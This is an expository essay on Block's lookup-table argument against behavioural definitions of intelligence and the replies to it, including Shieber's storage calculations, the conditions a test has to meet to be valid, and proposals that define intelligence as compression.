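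Block accepts that nobody could build the machine, but a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. A defender of the definition might retreat to the weaker claim that, by psychological law, everything with the capacity to converse sensibly is in fact intelligent. Block replies that the limits on storage come from physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, and human minds could still work exactly as they do now. A footnote gives what seems a better argument. If everything that converses sensibly does turn out to be intelligent, there is presumably a reason, for example that only a certain kind of cognitive structure can produce such conversation. We ought then to identify intelligence with that structure and treat the conversation as its effect.

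Block is less convincing when he suggests that a smaller machine might be physically possible after all. The team could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also imitate real people, who are easily bored and often inattentive, using a modest number of stored trees and some tricks like those in Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. McDermott objects that these reductions are tiny compared with the size of the tree, and that larger ones would change what kind of program it is. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A programmer could merge them by adding a slot that stores the name, but the program would then be keeping and using information, not just looking up replies. After enough improvements of this kind, it would no longer be obvious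 that the program was stupid.

The known tricks also soon fail. At a 1991 contest in Boston, where Block was a referee, a judge complained to a descendant of Weizenbaum's program, "You're trying to make this difficult for me, aren't you?" The program swapped the pronouns by rule and produced a garbled question that ended "difficult for you aren't you?"

### Martians and a borrowed game of chess

Many philosophers disliked psychologism because they thought it would make human psychology the standard for every mind. Block answers with a story about Martians. We meet them, learn their languages, enjoy their films and publish their articles in our journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices throughout. One design might draw inferences directly from ordinary sentences,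 using complicated rules. Another might first translate each sentence into a logical notation, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing sensible replies without requiring any particular alternative.

Block admits he can't say much about what the excluded machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing and suggests it may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He doesn't think he needs a fuller account, because we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive even if we didn't have a better one.

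A behaviourist may suspect that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block replies with the case of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones has black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second's reply back onto the first, and continues like this to the end, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones is certain to score one point out of two, from two draws or from a win and a loss, and he needs to know nothing about chess beyond how to copy a move. Once we find out, we stop calling him brilliant, and nobody would say that we had changed the meaning of the word. Our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that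 mislead.

This answers the charge of redefinition well, but it does not show what is wrong with the machine. Jones is closer to the two-way radio than to the machine, because the grandmasters see the position and think up the moves during the game. His fault is that the moves are not his own. Block's remarks about the programmers might lead a reader to conclude that the machine's fault is also that its cleverness is borrowed.

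In footnote 16 of the paper, Block rejects the view that the machine is unintelligent because it borrows its intelligence from its programmers. He imagines the same machine, with the same tapes, coming into existence through a cosmic accident. It would have no programmers to borrow from, yet Block says it would be just as unintelligent, since its processing is "of the most elementary sort". This makes the argument cleaner, because an answer's history can no longer settle whether a system is intelligent. But the chess story now gives the argument less support. Jones's case shows only that performance can mislead when the skill belongs to somebody else, and we have to judge from the machine itself whether it can also mislead when the skill belongs to nobody.

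Block also considers what he would say if humans turned out to work the way his machine does. He grants that he might then have to call the machine intelligent, if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us. He doesn't think this hurts his case, just as an atheist can admit that God would exist if he himself were God and still be an atheist. Block thinks common sense and experimental psychology both provide overwhelming evidence against the idea that we work by searching stored strings.

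### Time limits

The machine can converse for only an hour, or for whatever period its programmers planned. An examiner could exploit this by choosing the length of the test at random and not telling the programmers. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could keep going for ninety years and none for five hundred, so if intelligence required the ability to pass tests of every length, no human would have it.

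The natural response is that death and fatigue are accidents. A person with unlimited memory and a strong enough wish to continue could keep up the conversation for ever, whereas the machine would still come to the end of its list. Block "cheerfully" concedes this difference, but argues that his opponent has to accept psychologism to describe it. To say what a person could do with more memory and better motivation, the opponent must separate the mechanisms that handle language from those that handle memory and desire. These are claims about the inner organisation of the mind, which a behaviourist isn't allowed to use in a definition of intelligence. Block argues that much the same happens if a behaviourist adds a condition that the method must avoid exponentially growing demands on storage and search.

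The opponent might set aside only death from natural causes, a condition that doesn't mention the mind. Block replies that this may not be enough, because we don't know whether people can erase old memories to make room for new ones. If they can't, even an immortal person would eventually lose the ability to hold a conversation, and it would be strange to conclude that this person had never been intelligent.

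### Whether the machine's behaviour gives it away

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is evident from its linguistic behaviour, not from the nature of its processing. On this view, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami draws on Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

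This works only if the machine behaves differently from an intelligent person in some way that matters. One possible difference is that it can't tell the judge the time or comment on this morning's news, since its programmers wrote the replies beforehand. Ben-Yami had used the question "What is the time?" in 1993 against John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, such a room is impossible because the man couldn't answer correctly and any genuine speaker could.

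Block had already dealt with questions about the news. A person can be intelligent and know nothing of current events, so the machine's designers could write its replies as those of someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, has been away for twenty-five years. Questions about the time are no harder in principle. A designer could treat the time as one more input and store a separate reply for every minute, and the robot version of the machine already stores a response to everything its senses can register.

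The machine's behaviour after the hour raises a more serious objection. When we learn that the machine searches a list, we also learn that it will have nothing to say once the list ends, just as we expect a table of five-digit sums to fail on six digits. Perhaps this is what makes the machine seem stupid, in which case our intuition is about behaviour after all. But suppose that a woman has an hour to live and spends it talking to the judge. Like the machine, she will fall silent at the end, but what she said was still intelligent. A behaviourist would like to say that she could have gone on if she had lived, which brings back the difficulty of describing what she could have done. Ben-Yami's objection does show that Block can't simply assume that our verdict responds only to inner workings. But it doesn't seem to save the definition that Block attacked, since the machine meets every condition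 in it.

### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. He argues that we should compare a person with the whole system, table included. We tend to imagine a clerk who looks up replies in a huge book and understands none of them, and McDermott considers it a fallacy to attribute the clerk's ignorance to the machine. Every computer has some simple part that fetches the next instruction from a store, and nobody judges a chess program by how much chess knowledge that part contains.

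The tree diagram doesn't show whether a machine is intelligent either. Any computer that runs for an hour can receive only a finite number of inputs, so one could draw a tree of everything it might say, even if its program were intelligent. The tree shows which reply follows which remark, but not how the system produces the reply.

McDermott then shows how an intelligent program could become a table. As a small example, suppose the program that adds column by column will only ever receive five-digit numbers. Another program could run it in advance on all 8.1 billion pairs and replace the procedure with the results. The adder would then be the lookup table, and its answers would be the same as before.

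Suppose that cognitive science has produced an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha, which thinks if any program can. The model repeatedly reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge and waits for the next remark. Because the number of possible remarks is finite, an optimising program can give each one its own branch. Within a branch the remark is fixed, so the optimiser can work out the reply beforehand and leave only an instruction to print it. (Where the model would have used a random number, the optimiser picks one in advance.) It repeats the process for each later turn of the conversation until the hour is used up. The result is an immense list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which corresponds entry for entry to Block's table. The table does not contain the model's record that Bertha's husband is called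 Herb, only the word "Herb" in a vast number of ready-made replies.

McDermott asks at what point in this series of changes the program stopped being intelligent. No single change affects what it can do during the hour, and ordinary optimising software makes the same kinds of change on a smaller scale. McDermott concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table, so nobody can dismiss the table without argument.

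There are two problems with this. First, a series of small steps can lead from something that has a property to something that lacks it, even if no single step makes the difference, just as removing grains one at a time will get rid of a heap of sand. Second, the small example counts against it, because it's natural to say that the column-adder adds and that the finished table only contains sums that something else worked out.

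The optimiser also runs into a rule that McDermott sets earlier in the paper, that a table doesn't count as a fair contestant if actors produced it by playing out every possible conversation. If one actor answered the judge directly, that would plainly be cheating. A huge troupe could instead prepare answers one remark ahead of the judge, then two, and so on until everything is ready before the test begins. McDermott argues that the judge is still talking to actors at every stage, so the finished table is only a delayed transmission of their thoughts. But the optimiser has to do something very similar. To find out what Bertha would say, it has to carry out the model's reasoning for every remark in every possible conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, the thinking seems to happen while the optimiser builds the table, and the table is again a recording. McDermott calls the transformations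 "perfectly mindless", which may be true of the optimiser's own rules but isn't obviously true of the reasoning they carry out.

So Block's counterexample probably still stands, but McDermott has made it harder to say what the machine lacks. Its simple search routine can't be all that is wrong with it, since intelligent programs also run on simple routines. Block needs his idea of richness to explain why a working model of Aunt Bertha has a mind and a full record of the model's answers does not. To refute a definition, it may be enough that the record seems clearly to have no mind, but that would not be enough to judge a real system that falls between the model and the record.

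### What follows for tests

If Block is right, no capacity for behaviour is by definition enough for intelligence. His conclusion has been influential. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses on the philosophy of artificial intelligence start from psychologism.

How Block's argument bears on AGI depends on what a test-based definition is for. Someone who says that general intelligence simply is a high enough score on a battery of tests is making the claim Block attacks, and a large enough lookup table is a counterexample. The battery's designers could answer that "AGI" is a technical term they may define as they like, and a counterexample can't refute a stipulated definition. But then the lookup table would count as AGI too, and anyone who wanted to infer that a system thinks because it is labeled AGI would need a further argument.

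Test scores can still be good evidence of intelligence if the argument is right. Block writes that "performance is evidence for competence", and that it is rational for the rest of us to believe that something thinks if the people who think best about thinking judge that it does.

Two papers on language models disagree about how far Block's example undermines behavioural tests. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) adapts the example to a robot that uses a table of everything a particular person, Val, would say in reply to any sounds she heard. The robot could pass some tests, such as the false belief task, because the table could contain all the right answers. Psychologists use this task to find out whether a child understands that somebody else can be mistaken. The paper nevertheless denies that Block's conclusion defeats its own method, which relies on behavioural tests. *Understanding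 AI* (2024) accepts McDermott's point that such a table is at best a logical possibility, but still concludes that behavioural methods can never completely rule out a system that talks sensibly and understands nothing.

That conclusion is correct if the standard is logical proof. To an examiner who accepts a small chance of error, a much smaller device that could pass without intelligence would matter far more than Block's machine. Block never showed how to build one, apart from sketching a hybrid with a few trees and some tricks.

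## The reply that a long random test rules out lookup

Block's machine needs a store larger than the universe to get through an hour's conversation, so one way to repair the behaviourist's definition is to forbid stores of that kind. If the judge can choose among ten remarks at every turn, the machine needs ten stored replies for the first turn, another hundred for the second and another thousand for the third. The store grows exponentially, because each turn needs ten times as many replies as the one before. Under the amended definition, a system that replies sensibly is intelligent only if the resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

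### Block's answer to the amended definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this objection at a conference in 1978, responding to an early version of Block's paper. It appears in the published paper as Objection 8. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, held a similar view. They wrote that intelligence has to avert an "exponential explosion of search". A chess player, for example, can't examine every possible line of play and has to find good moves some other way.

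Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted psychologism. The amendment puts only a mild condition on inner workings, but behaviourism doesn't allow any conditions on them.

Block also asks what it means to "avert" an explosion. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, the definition might exclude humans, because our thinking may rely on methods whose demands grow exponentially and may succeed only because the problems we deal with are short. If it means postponing the explosion long enough to be practical, Block says his own machine might qualify, because clever engineers might shrink its table enough to last through a reasonable test.

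Block's last complaint is that the amendment is ad hoc, so another counterexample could soon require another amendment. He imagines a computer that stores the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates what your fingers would type next. A longer conversation would not need a bigger machine, because the computer would keep solving the same equations. Yet Block thinks it would only be computing trajectories, even when you would be doing philosophy. He is similarly doubtful about a robot that works out your replies from a description of your psychology. These examples are weaker than the table, since many people would say that a complete simulation of a thinker does think. According to Shieber, Block later said that his remarks about the psychological simulation went too far.

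The dilemma is more serious, but half of it depends on how long a table could postpone the explosion, a factual question that Shieber answered by calculation.

### What a random sample shows

Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable and that intelligence may require certain inner workings, but he argues that behaviour can reveal whether a system has them. A boy who wants to miss school can fake a cold, because he can cough without having the germ that causes colds. But it would be silly to say that someone who has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian was only faking fluency. Critics of Turing's test think intelligence is like the cold and depends on a hidden cause. Shieber replies that even if they are right, a conversation can test for that cause.

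Shieber points out that the exponential growth in Block's machine is in the size of its store, not in the time it takes to search it. He therefore requires a system to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He doesn't consider this requirement ad hoc, because what bothers people about the machine is that it has memorised its answers, and the requirement is a precise way to rule that out.

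He borrows the idea of interactive proof to show that a conversation can test for this, and explains it with a puzzle about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one produces the other. A square and a triangle with a tail both have four points and four lines, but no renaming turns one into the other. Suppose Peter claims that two graphs with thousands of points are different, and Victoria can't compare them herself.

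Victoria secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, renames its points at random and shows Peter the result. Peter has to say which graph she started with. If the two graphs are different, he can compare the scrambled copy with each of them and be right every time. If they are the same, the copy matches both equally well and he can only guess. If his claim that they differ is false, he therefore passes k rounds with probability 1/2^k, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds. Victoria knows her remaining chance of error and can reduce it by playing more rounds, though she never gets a logical proof that the graphs differ.

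A test of conversation has to establish a general ability, and Shieber uses a dartboard to illustrate how it could. Part of the board is red, but you don't know how much. You throw darts that land evenly at random, and three-quarters of them hit the red part. If you threw only four darts, the red part might well be small. Even if it covered just half the board, three or more of the four would hit it about 31 per cent of the time. If you threw 100 darts and 75 hit the red part, it almost certainly covers more than half the board.

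Here each dart stands for a conversation chosen at random from all those a judge could hold, and the red part stands for the conversations the system can handle. Shieber assumes, for the sake of argument, that a system has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. He doesn't require all of them, because people sometimes fail to make sense too. The judge holds k conversations, and the system passes if it does well in more than 75 per cent of them.

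The error bound is easiest to derive by counting failures. A system that can handle fewer than half of all conversations will on average fail more than k/2 of the k tests. To pass, it must fail fewer than k/4, which is less than half of that number. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, limits how often luck can help this much. If a system would on average fail μ independent tests, the chance that it fails fewer than (1 − δ)μ of them is below e^(−μδ²/2). In the borderline case μ is k/2 and δ is 1/2, so the chance is below

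e^(−(k/2)(1/2)²/2) = e^(−k/16).

Systems that can handle less have an even smaller chance. The chance is at most about 1 in 520 for 100 conversations, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

For 300 conversations, Shieber gives a figure of 1 in 10^10 and says that at that rate we should expect no false passes in a population the size of humanity. The same figure appears in a shorter version for AI researchers, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). The figure is a miscalculation, since e^(−18.75) is about 1 in 140 million, which would allow nearly 60 false passes among eight billion people. The error doesn't damage the argument, because the Chernoff bound is only a loose upper limit. The exact chance that a system able to handle just half of all conversations passes 225 or more out of 300 is below 1 in 10^17.

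The bound limits the chance that a system without the capacity will pass, which is easily confused with the chance that a system that has passed lacks the capacity. Suppose an examiner holds 100 conversations with each of 520,000 machines, only one of which has the capacity. The bound allows about a thousand of the others to pass by luck, so a pass might still be weak evidence. With 1,000 conversations each, the difference between the two chances stops mattering in practice unless capable machines are almost unimaginably rare.

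The percentages can also be changed. Shieber considers requiring success in 80 per cent of all conversations, and allows that some intelligent people might succeed in only 85 per cent. With a pass mark halfway between the two, the same formula gives e^(−k/640), so the judge needs forty times as many conversations for the same bound. The chance of error still falls exponentially as the number of conversations grows.

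### How long a table could last

The sample matters because it is evidence about conversations that never took place. A machine that had to answer only the questions in the test could store just those answers, in a table that grew in proportion to the test's length. But a table that can handle half of everything the judge might have said must double in size for every further yes-or-no choice the judge can make.

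Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), shows how quickly a lookup table becomes impossible for addition. A list of twenty ten-digit numbers fits on one page, but there are 10^200 such lists, and a complete table needs a sum for each. A partial table might hold 10^20 of the sums, which Levesque thought was about the most anyone could then store. But the chance that a randomly chosen list would be in that table is 1 in 10^180.

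Shieber does a similar calculation for English. His critical test length is the length of conversation beyond which no physically possible machine could have stored all the answers. To find it, he first estimates an upper limit on storage. He supposes that a machine could store one bit in every cube 10^-35 metres wide, which is roughly the Planck length. He argues that storing information in a smaller region would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. A cubic metre could then hold 10^105 bits. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits. Shieber raises this limit to 10^200 bits to be safe.

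If the judge's remarks contain n bits of information, the judge could have said about 2^n different things. Even if each reply took up only one bit, a store of 10^200 bits would be full when n reached log₂ 10^200, or about 664. Shieber rounds this to 670. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit of information on average, so 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, that takes about 42 seconds to say.

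This result hardly depends on the details of the physics, because each extra bit of conversation doubles the table. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the critical length would still be only about 800 words, or four minutes of talk. Having to handle only half of all conversations doesn't help the machine much either, because leaving out the other half saves one bit, or about one character.

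Counting every possible string of words gives an even larger table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, for which a table needs 10^400 entries, most of them gibberish. Shieber's figure of five bits a word, which allows for the predictability of English, gives about 10^150 conversations of that length, still too many for anyone to store.

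A later paper makes the limit tighter. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes into account how long signals need to travel through the store. A memory billions of light years across is no use to a machine that has to answer within a minute, because nothing travels faster than light. If the conversation lasts 27 seconds, every entry the machine uses has to be within 27 light-seconds, and a store of that radius can hold the replies for only about 27 seconds of talk. The size of the universe then no longer matters. These are Shieber's results for different stores:

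| Store | Critical test length |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, one bit in every Planck-length cube | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, but small enough for a signal to cross in time | about 27 seconds |
| Small enough for a signal to cross in time, with capacity limited by surface area | about 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The surface-area limit comes from work on quantum gravity, which suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. Shieber uses this against Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter, because the limit holds however finely matter can be divided. The limit is theoretical and hasn't been measured, but the last row of the table is probably more useful. It describes a ball of memory two miles across that, at a storage density Shieber considers reasonable, would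 be full after fewer than twenty words.

These times cover only what the judge says. McDermott points out that the index doesn't need to include the machine's replies, because the judge's remarks determine them. If the judge and machine talk for equal lengths of time, the conversation can be twice as long, or about 73 seconds for the first row and 11 for the last. A thousand conversations of two minutes each would exceed all these limits and take about 33 hours, which is tedious for the judge but possible.

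So a pure lookup table would grow too large to pass even a short test, and Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines fails. This is a convincing answer to the second half of Block's dilemma. It is compatible with psychologism, since Shieber agrees that how a system stores its answers may matter, but it means an examiner can learn something about that storage without opening the machine.

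### The conditions a test has to meet

Both steps of the argument depend on how the judge chooses the questions. In the puzzle about graphs, even if the graphs were the same, Peter could answer correctly every time if he saw Victoria's coin or had agreed on the sequence with her beforehand. A judge of conversation can ruin the test by keeping to subjects that the machine's builders have prepared. Researchers call this a cooked demo, and Shieber says such demos have made people in his field sceptical of published transcripts.

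A genuine transcript and a faked one can contain exactly the same words. Victoria could write out twenty successful rounds without Peter, because she always knows the right answer. An interactive proof therefore convinces only the person who asked the questions and knows that they were random and secret. A reviewer objected that readers of scientific papers also have to trust someone else's experiment. Shieber agreed, but replied that this trust rests on evidence, since wrong or faked results sometimes come to light and we can see that they are rare. Readers of a published test score need similar grounds for trusting the examiner.

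The judge also has to make sure that the system isn't getting its replies from someone else. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. Each judge has a sensible conversation, but it is with the other judge.

A fixed public exam meets none of these conditions. If it has 2,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each, every answer takes two bits, so the whole key takes 625 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of text. If the examiner shuffles the questions, the machine can recognise each one by an eight-byte code calculated from its wording, which adds 20,000 bytes. Written answers of up to 100 characters would take up to 250,000 bytes. Even then, the complete table would be smaller than many photographs on a phone.

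Choosing questions at random from this exam wouldn't rule out lookup. If the examiner picks 300 of the 2,500 questions and the machine gets them all right, the sampling argument correctly shows that it can answer at least half of the exam. But the storage argument fails, because it requires more possible questions than could be stored, and a list that people have written out in full can always be stored. Specifying one question out of 2,500 takes fewer than 12 bits, compared with the 664 needed to fill Shieber's universe.

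An examiner can get a large enough range of questions by generating them instead of listing them. Levesque uses lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and there are as many possible lists as there are bits in the universe, by Shieber's generous estimate. Anyone can make such a list with a ten-sided die, and a single one is enough, because any table that could exist has only a negligible chance of containing the answer.

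Burnell and colleagues ask for held-out tests, which are a partial remedy. These tests meet the condition of secrecy, so a builder has to prepare for everything the examiner might plausibly have asked. How much that is depends on the examiner's imagination, and if all the secret questions resemble published ones, a much smaller store of answers may be enough. Secrecy is also hard to confirm with language models. They learn from so much text that, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, it can be hard to know whether they have seen a particular test before.

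### Judges who don't sample evenly

The bound e^(−k/16) assumes that the judge draws each conversation independently, and with equal probability, from all possible conversations. Real judges don't do this, and it isn't clear that they should. McDermott calculates that there are about 7 × 10^988 strings of 500 keyboard characters, almost all of them gibberish. A judge who drew evenly from these would learn only how the system responds to nonsense. The phrase "half of all possible conversations" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which conversations to include and how much weight to give each one.

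Judges who choose their own questions tend to ask about familiar things, such as the weather or where the other person lives, and builders can prepare for that. Suppose the judges' remarks are ten times as predictable as ordinary English, so that each character carries a tenth of a bit. All the times in the table then become ten times as long. The store as large as the universe would last for about six minutes of the judge's talk, and the store with a one-mile radius for just under one minute. A pure lookup table that anyone could build would still fail quickly, but a thousand successful conversations of this sort would show only that the system can handle small talk.

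Contests have made the problem worse. McDermott reports that judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's test, usually had five minutes, knew little about artificial intelligence and were told not to probe too sharply. Contestants learned to invent zany characters, to ask questions that would make the judges talk about themselves, and to print long prepared speeches that used up the time. The programs had no knowledge and couldn't keep to a topic. McDermott says they were "ridiculously easy to expose" if a judge tried.

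A judge who is free to choose the questions can also do better than one who samples them evenly. Shieber notes that judges are likely to base new tests on what they noticed in earlier ones, which can in theory reduce the error rate dramatically. For example, if a machine has been vague about its childhood, a judge can ask for the name of its school and return to it ten minutes later. The simple formula doesn't cover this kind of questioning, so the judge may have stronger evidence but no exact figure for the chance of error.

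### What could still pass

Shieber's argument removes Block's objection to treating Turing's test as sufficient for intelligence, but it doesn't prove that the test is sufficient, and he allows that a different objection may succeed. "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too", he writes. Inferring intelligence from a passed test still requires the premise that a capacity for sensible conversation, together with compact storage, is enough for intelligence.

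Addition shows why this premise needs its own defence. A spreadsheet can total any list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and we can be sure it hasn't stored the answers. It has the general and compact ability that Shieber's argument is designed to detect, but only for sums, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. If conversation is different, it must be because conversation demands much more than addition does, and not just because there are too many answers to store.

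Levesque tries to show that once lookup is impossible, only the real ability can explain success. He imagines a person who can't add and who follows instructions in a book. One such book is the impossible table of 10^200 sums, and another is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque says that anyone who memorised the pamphlet would know how to add, even without realising that the procedure had anything to do with numbers.

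Levesque also considers a third book, which stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and explains how to use these sums to add a list of twenty. Although the table is enormous, he still counts the procedure as addition. The procedure treats each ten-digit number as a single digit, so the person is adding in base ten billion instead of base ten. He argues that any workable method has to split up the list, look up or calculate smaller results and combine them, and that this is what adding is. Lookup can therefore be part of a real ability, as it is when children memorize their tables.

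Levesque applies this to Searle's Chinese room. If nobody can write a book that lets its reader produce the right sums without teaching them to add, he sees no reason to believe that a book could let its reader produce good replies in Chinese without teaching them Chinese. He admits that we know too little about what such a book would contain to say anything definite, and puts the burden of proof on Searle.

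The comparison with arithmetic is helpful, but a sum has only one right answer, while a remark has many sensible replies, some of which fit almost anything. Aunt Bertha could say "I'm afraid you've lost me, dear" after half the remarks a judge might make. Block's hybrid of a few stored trees and some tricks relied on this. McDermott is right that nobody has built a hybrid that can survive an hour of serious questioning. But Shieber's calculation doesn't rule one out, because a device that gives the same reply to millions of different remarks doesn't need a separate entry for each. Only a judge who refuses to accept vague answers is likely to expose such a device.

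## The proposal that intelligence is compression

Shieber uses compact storage as evidence that a system hasn't memorised its answers. Other researchers go further and treat compactness as part of intelligence itself. In their view, Block's machine is stupid because it stores its replies one by one, while an intelligent system compresses what it knows, learning something once and using it many times.

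Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed requiring a machine to pass Turing's test and also to "have a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain", as Sanghi and Dowe put it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003). According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, the added requirement was meant to rebut Searle's Chinese room argument and to test for inductive learning. Inductive learning is the ability to infer a general rule from examples, which is necessary for intelligence but possibly not sufficient. Working independently, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado wrote in 1998 that "intelligence is the ability of explanatory compression".

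### Why short descriptions help with new cases

Compression is related to thinking because a short description of old cases often covers new ones too.

Suppose you have to send a friend the answers to 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. Your friend has the questions but can't add. Each answer takes 11 bits, so a plain list takes 11,000 bits. You could instead send an adding program of, say, 1,000 bits. If your answer sheet has ten misprints that you must reproduce, you also send ten exceptions. Each needs 10 bits to identify the sum and 11 bits for the misprinted answer, so the whole message takes 1,210 bits. Unlike the list, the program also lets your friend solve new sums.

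The Minimum Message Length principle, which Dowe and Hajek drew on, describes data in a two-part message. The first part states a theory, and the second gives whatever the theory leaves unexplained. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest, so a more complicated theory is better only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first. Sanghi and Dowe think that inductive learning is perhaps the most impressive part of intelligence, and that we count Newton, Darwin and Einstein as great minds mainly because of the theories they inferred this way.

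Hernández-Orallo turned the idea into the C-test, in which people continue a series of letters. In an easy series, such as a, d, g, j, the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because two series alternate: a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. A computer generates the series and keeps those whose shortest pattern has no alternative of similar complexity, so that one answer is clearly best. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But when Sanghi and Dowe's small program succeeded on IQ tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test may cover only part of intelligence.

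A related proposal is to test how well a machine can compress ordinary text. A program that predicts text well can also store it in few bits, because it can give likely words short codes. A word with a predicted probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Mahoney (1999) argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that compressing text as far as possible is harder than winning Turing's game, and that the compression achieved on a standard text could therefore serve as an objective test. Because a contestant could cheat by hiding the whole text inside the program that unpacks it, the Hutter Prize, a later competition of this kind, also counts the size of that program.

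Good prediction doesn't always come with an explanation. One can predict well by averaging over every theory that fits the evidence, giving simpler theories more weight, but an average of Ptolemy's, Newton's and Einstein's theories doesn't explain how the planets move. Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011), in *Compression and intelligence*, warn against a "naive view" of intelligence as compression. For agents that have limited resources and cooperate with others, they prefer two-part messages to such averages, presumably because an agent can tell others a single theory.

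### Aaronson's argument from complexity

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson analyzes the table using computational complexity, the study of how the resources needed for a task grow with its size. His 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* treats the length of the conversation as the size of the task. Doubling that length squares the number of entries in the table. If a program's size and running time grow polynomially, doubling the length only multiplies them by a fixed factor, such as four or eight.

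Aaronson uses this to clarify what sceptics about AI can claim. For any fixed length of conversation, some program could pass Turing's test, because the table could. A sceptic who says that no computer could ever behave like a person must therefore mean that no efficient program could, and that claim needs evidence about computing resources. The essay also considers the view that the table has no mind but an efficient program that gave the same replies would have one. Aaronson finds this view interesting because it would give the difference between polynomial and exponential growth a metaphysical importance, but he doesn't commit to it.

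Growth rates capture what seems wrong with the table, but they are less informative about a single machine, which has only one size. A program whose resource needs grew in proportion to 1.0000001^n, where n is the number of characters in a conversation, would count as exponential, yet it would need only about 10 per cent more for a million characters than for one. To apply the idea to an actual system, we need to know how much it stores and how much it can do with what it stores.

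### A score for compactness

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Kang-Sin Choi combines the two quantities in one score. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

C(S) is the system's description length, the number of bits in its program and stored data. For a lookup table, this is the number of entries times the bits in each, and for a neural network it is the total size of the weights. Scratch paper and other working space don't count. N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. The logarithm is to base 2 because C is in bits.

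Choi defines independence using the length of the shortest program, as Chollet does for difficulty. K(o) is the length of the shortest program that produces an output o, and K(o | o′) is the length when the program is also given another output, o′. The two outputs are independent if K(o | o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′ | o) ≈ K(o′), so neither helps to describe the other. This stops a system from earning credit by rephrasing the same answer.

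Take all sums of two numbers from 000 to 999. There are 10^6 pairs, and log₂ 10^6 is about 19.9. The largest sum is 1,998, so each entry in a table needs 11 bits and the table needs 11 million. An adding program might need 1,000 bits. Here are their scores, with those for six-digit numbers and two of Choi's own examples:

| System | log₂ N | C, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of three-digit sums | 19.9 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 0.0000018 |
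| Adding program, three digits | 19.9 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Table of six-digit sums | 39.9 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 0.0000000000019 |
| Adding program, six digits | 39.9 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Single logic gate | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Block's machine, 100-word conversations | 1,300 | 10^403 | 10^-400 |

(The first four rows count pairs of numbers, as Choi does for multiplication. The definition refers to outputs, and three-digit sums have only 1,999 different values. Counting those instead would roughly halve the first two scores.)

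The program and the table give the same answers, but the program scores about 11,000 times higher on three-digit sums. As the numbers get longer, the program's score rises and the table's falls sharply. Block's machine has 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each, so its score is effectively zero.

The logic gate, however, beats the adding program in both rows, and the program doesn't overtake it until 38 digits. Choi therefore puts little weight on the score at any one size and looks at how it changes with n, the size of the domain, such as the number of digits. A system "knows" a domain if N grows without limit as n increases while C stays fixed, and memorises if C has to grow with the number of outputs.

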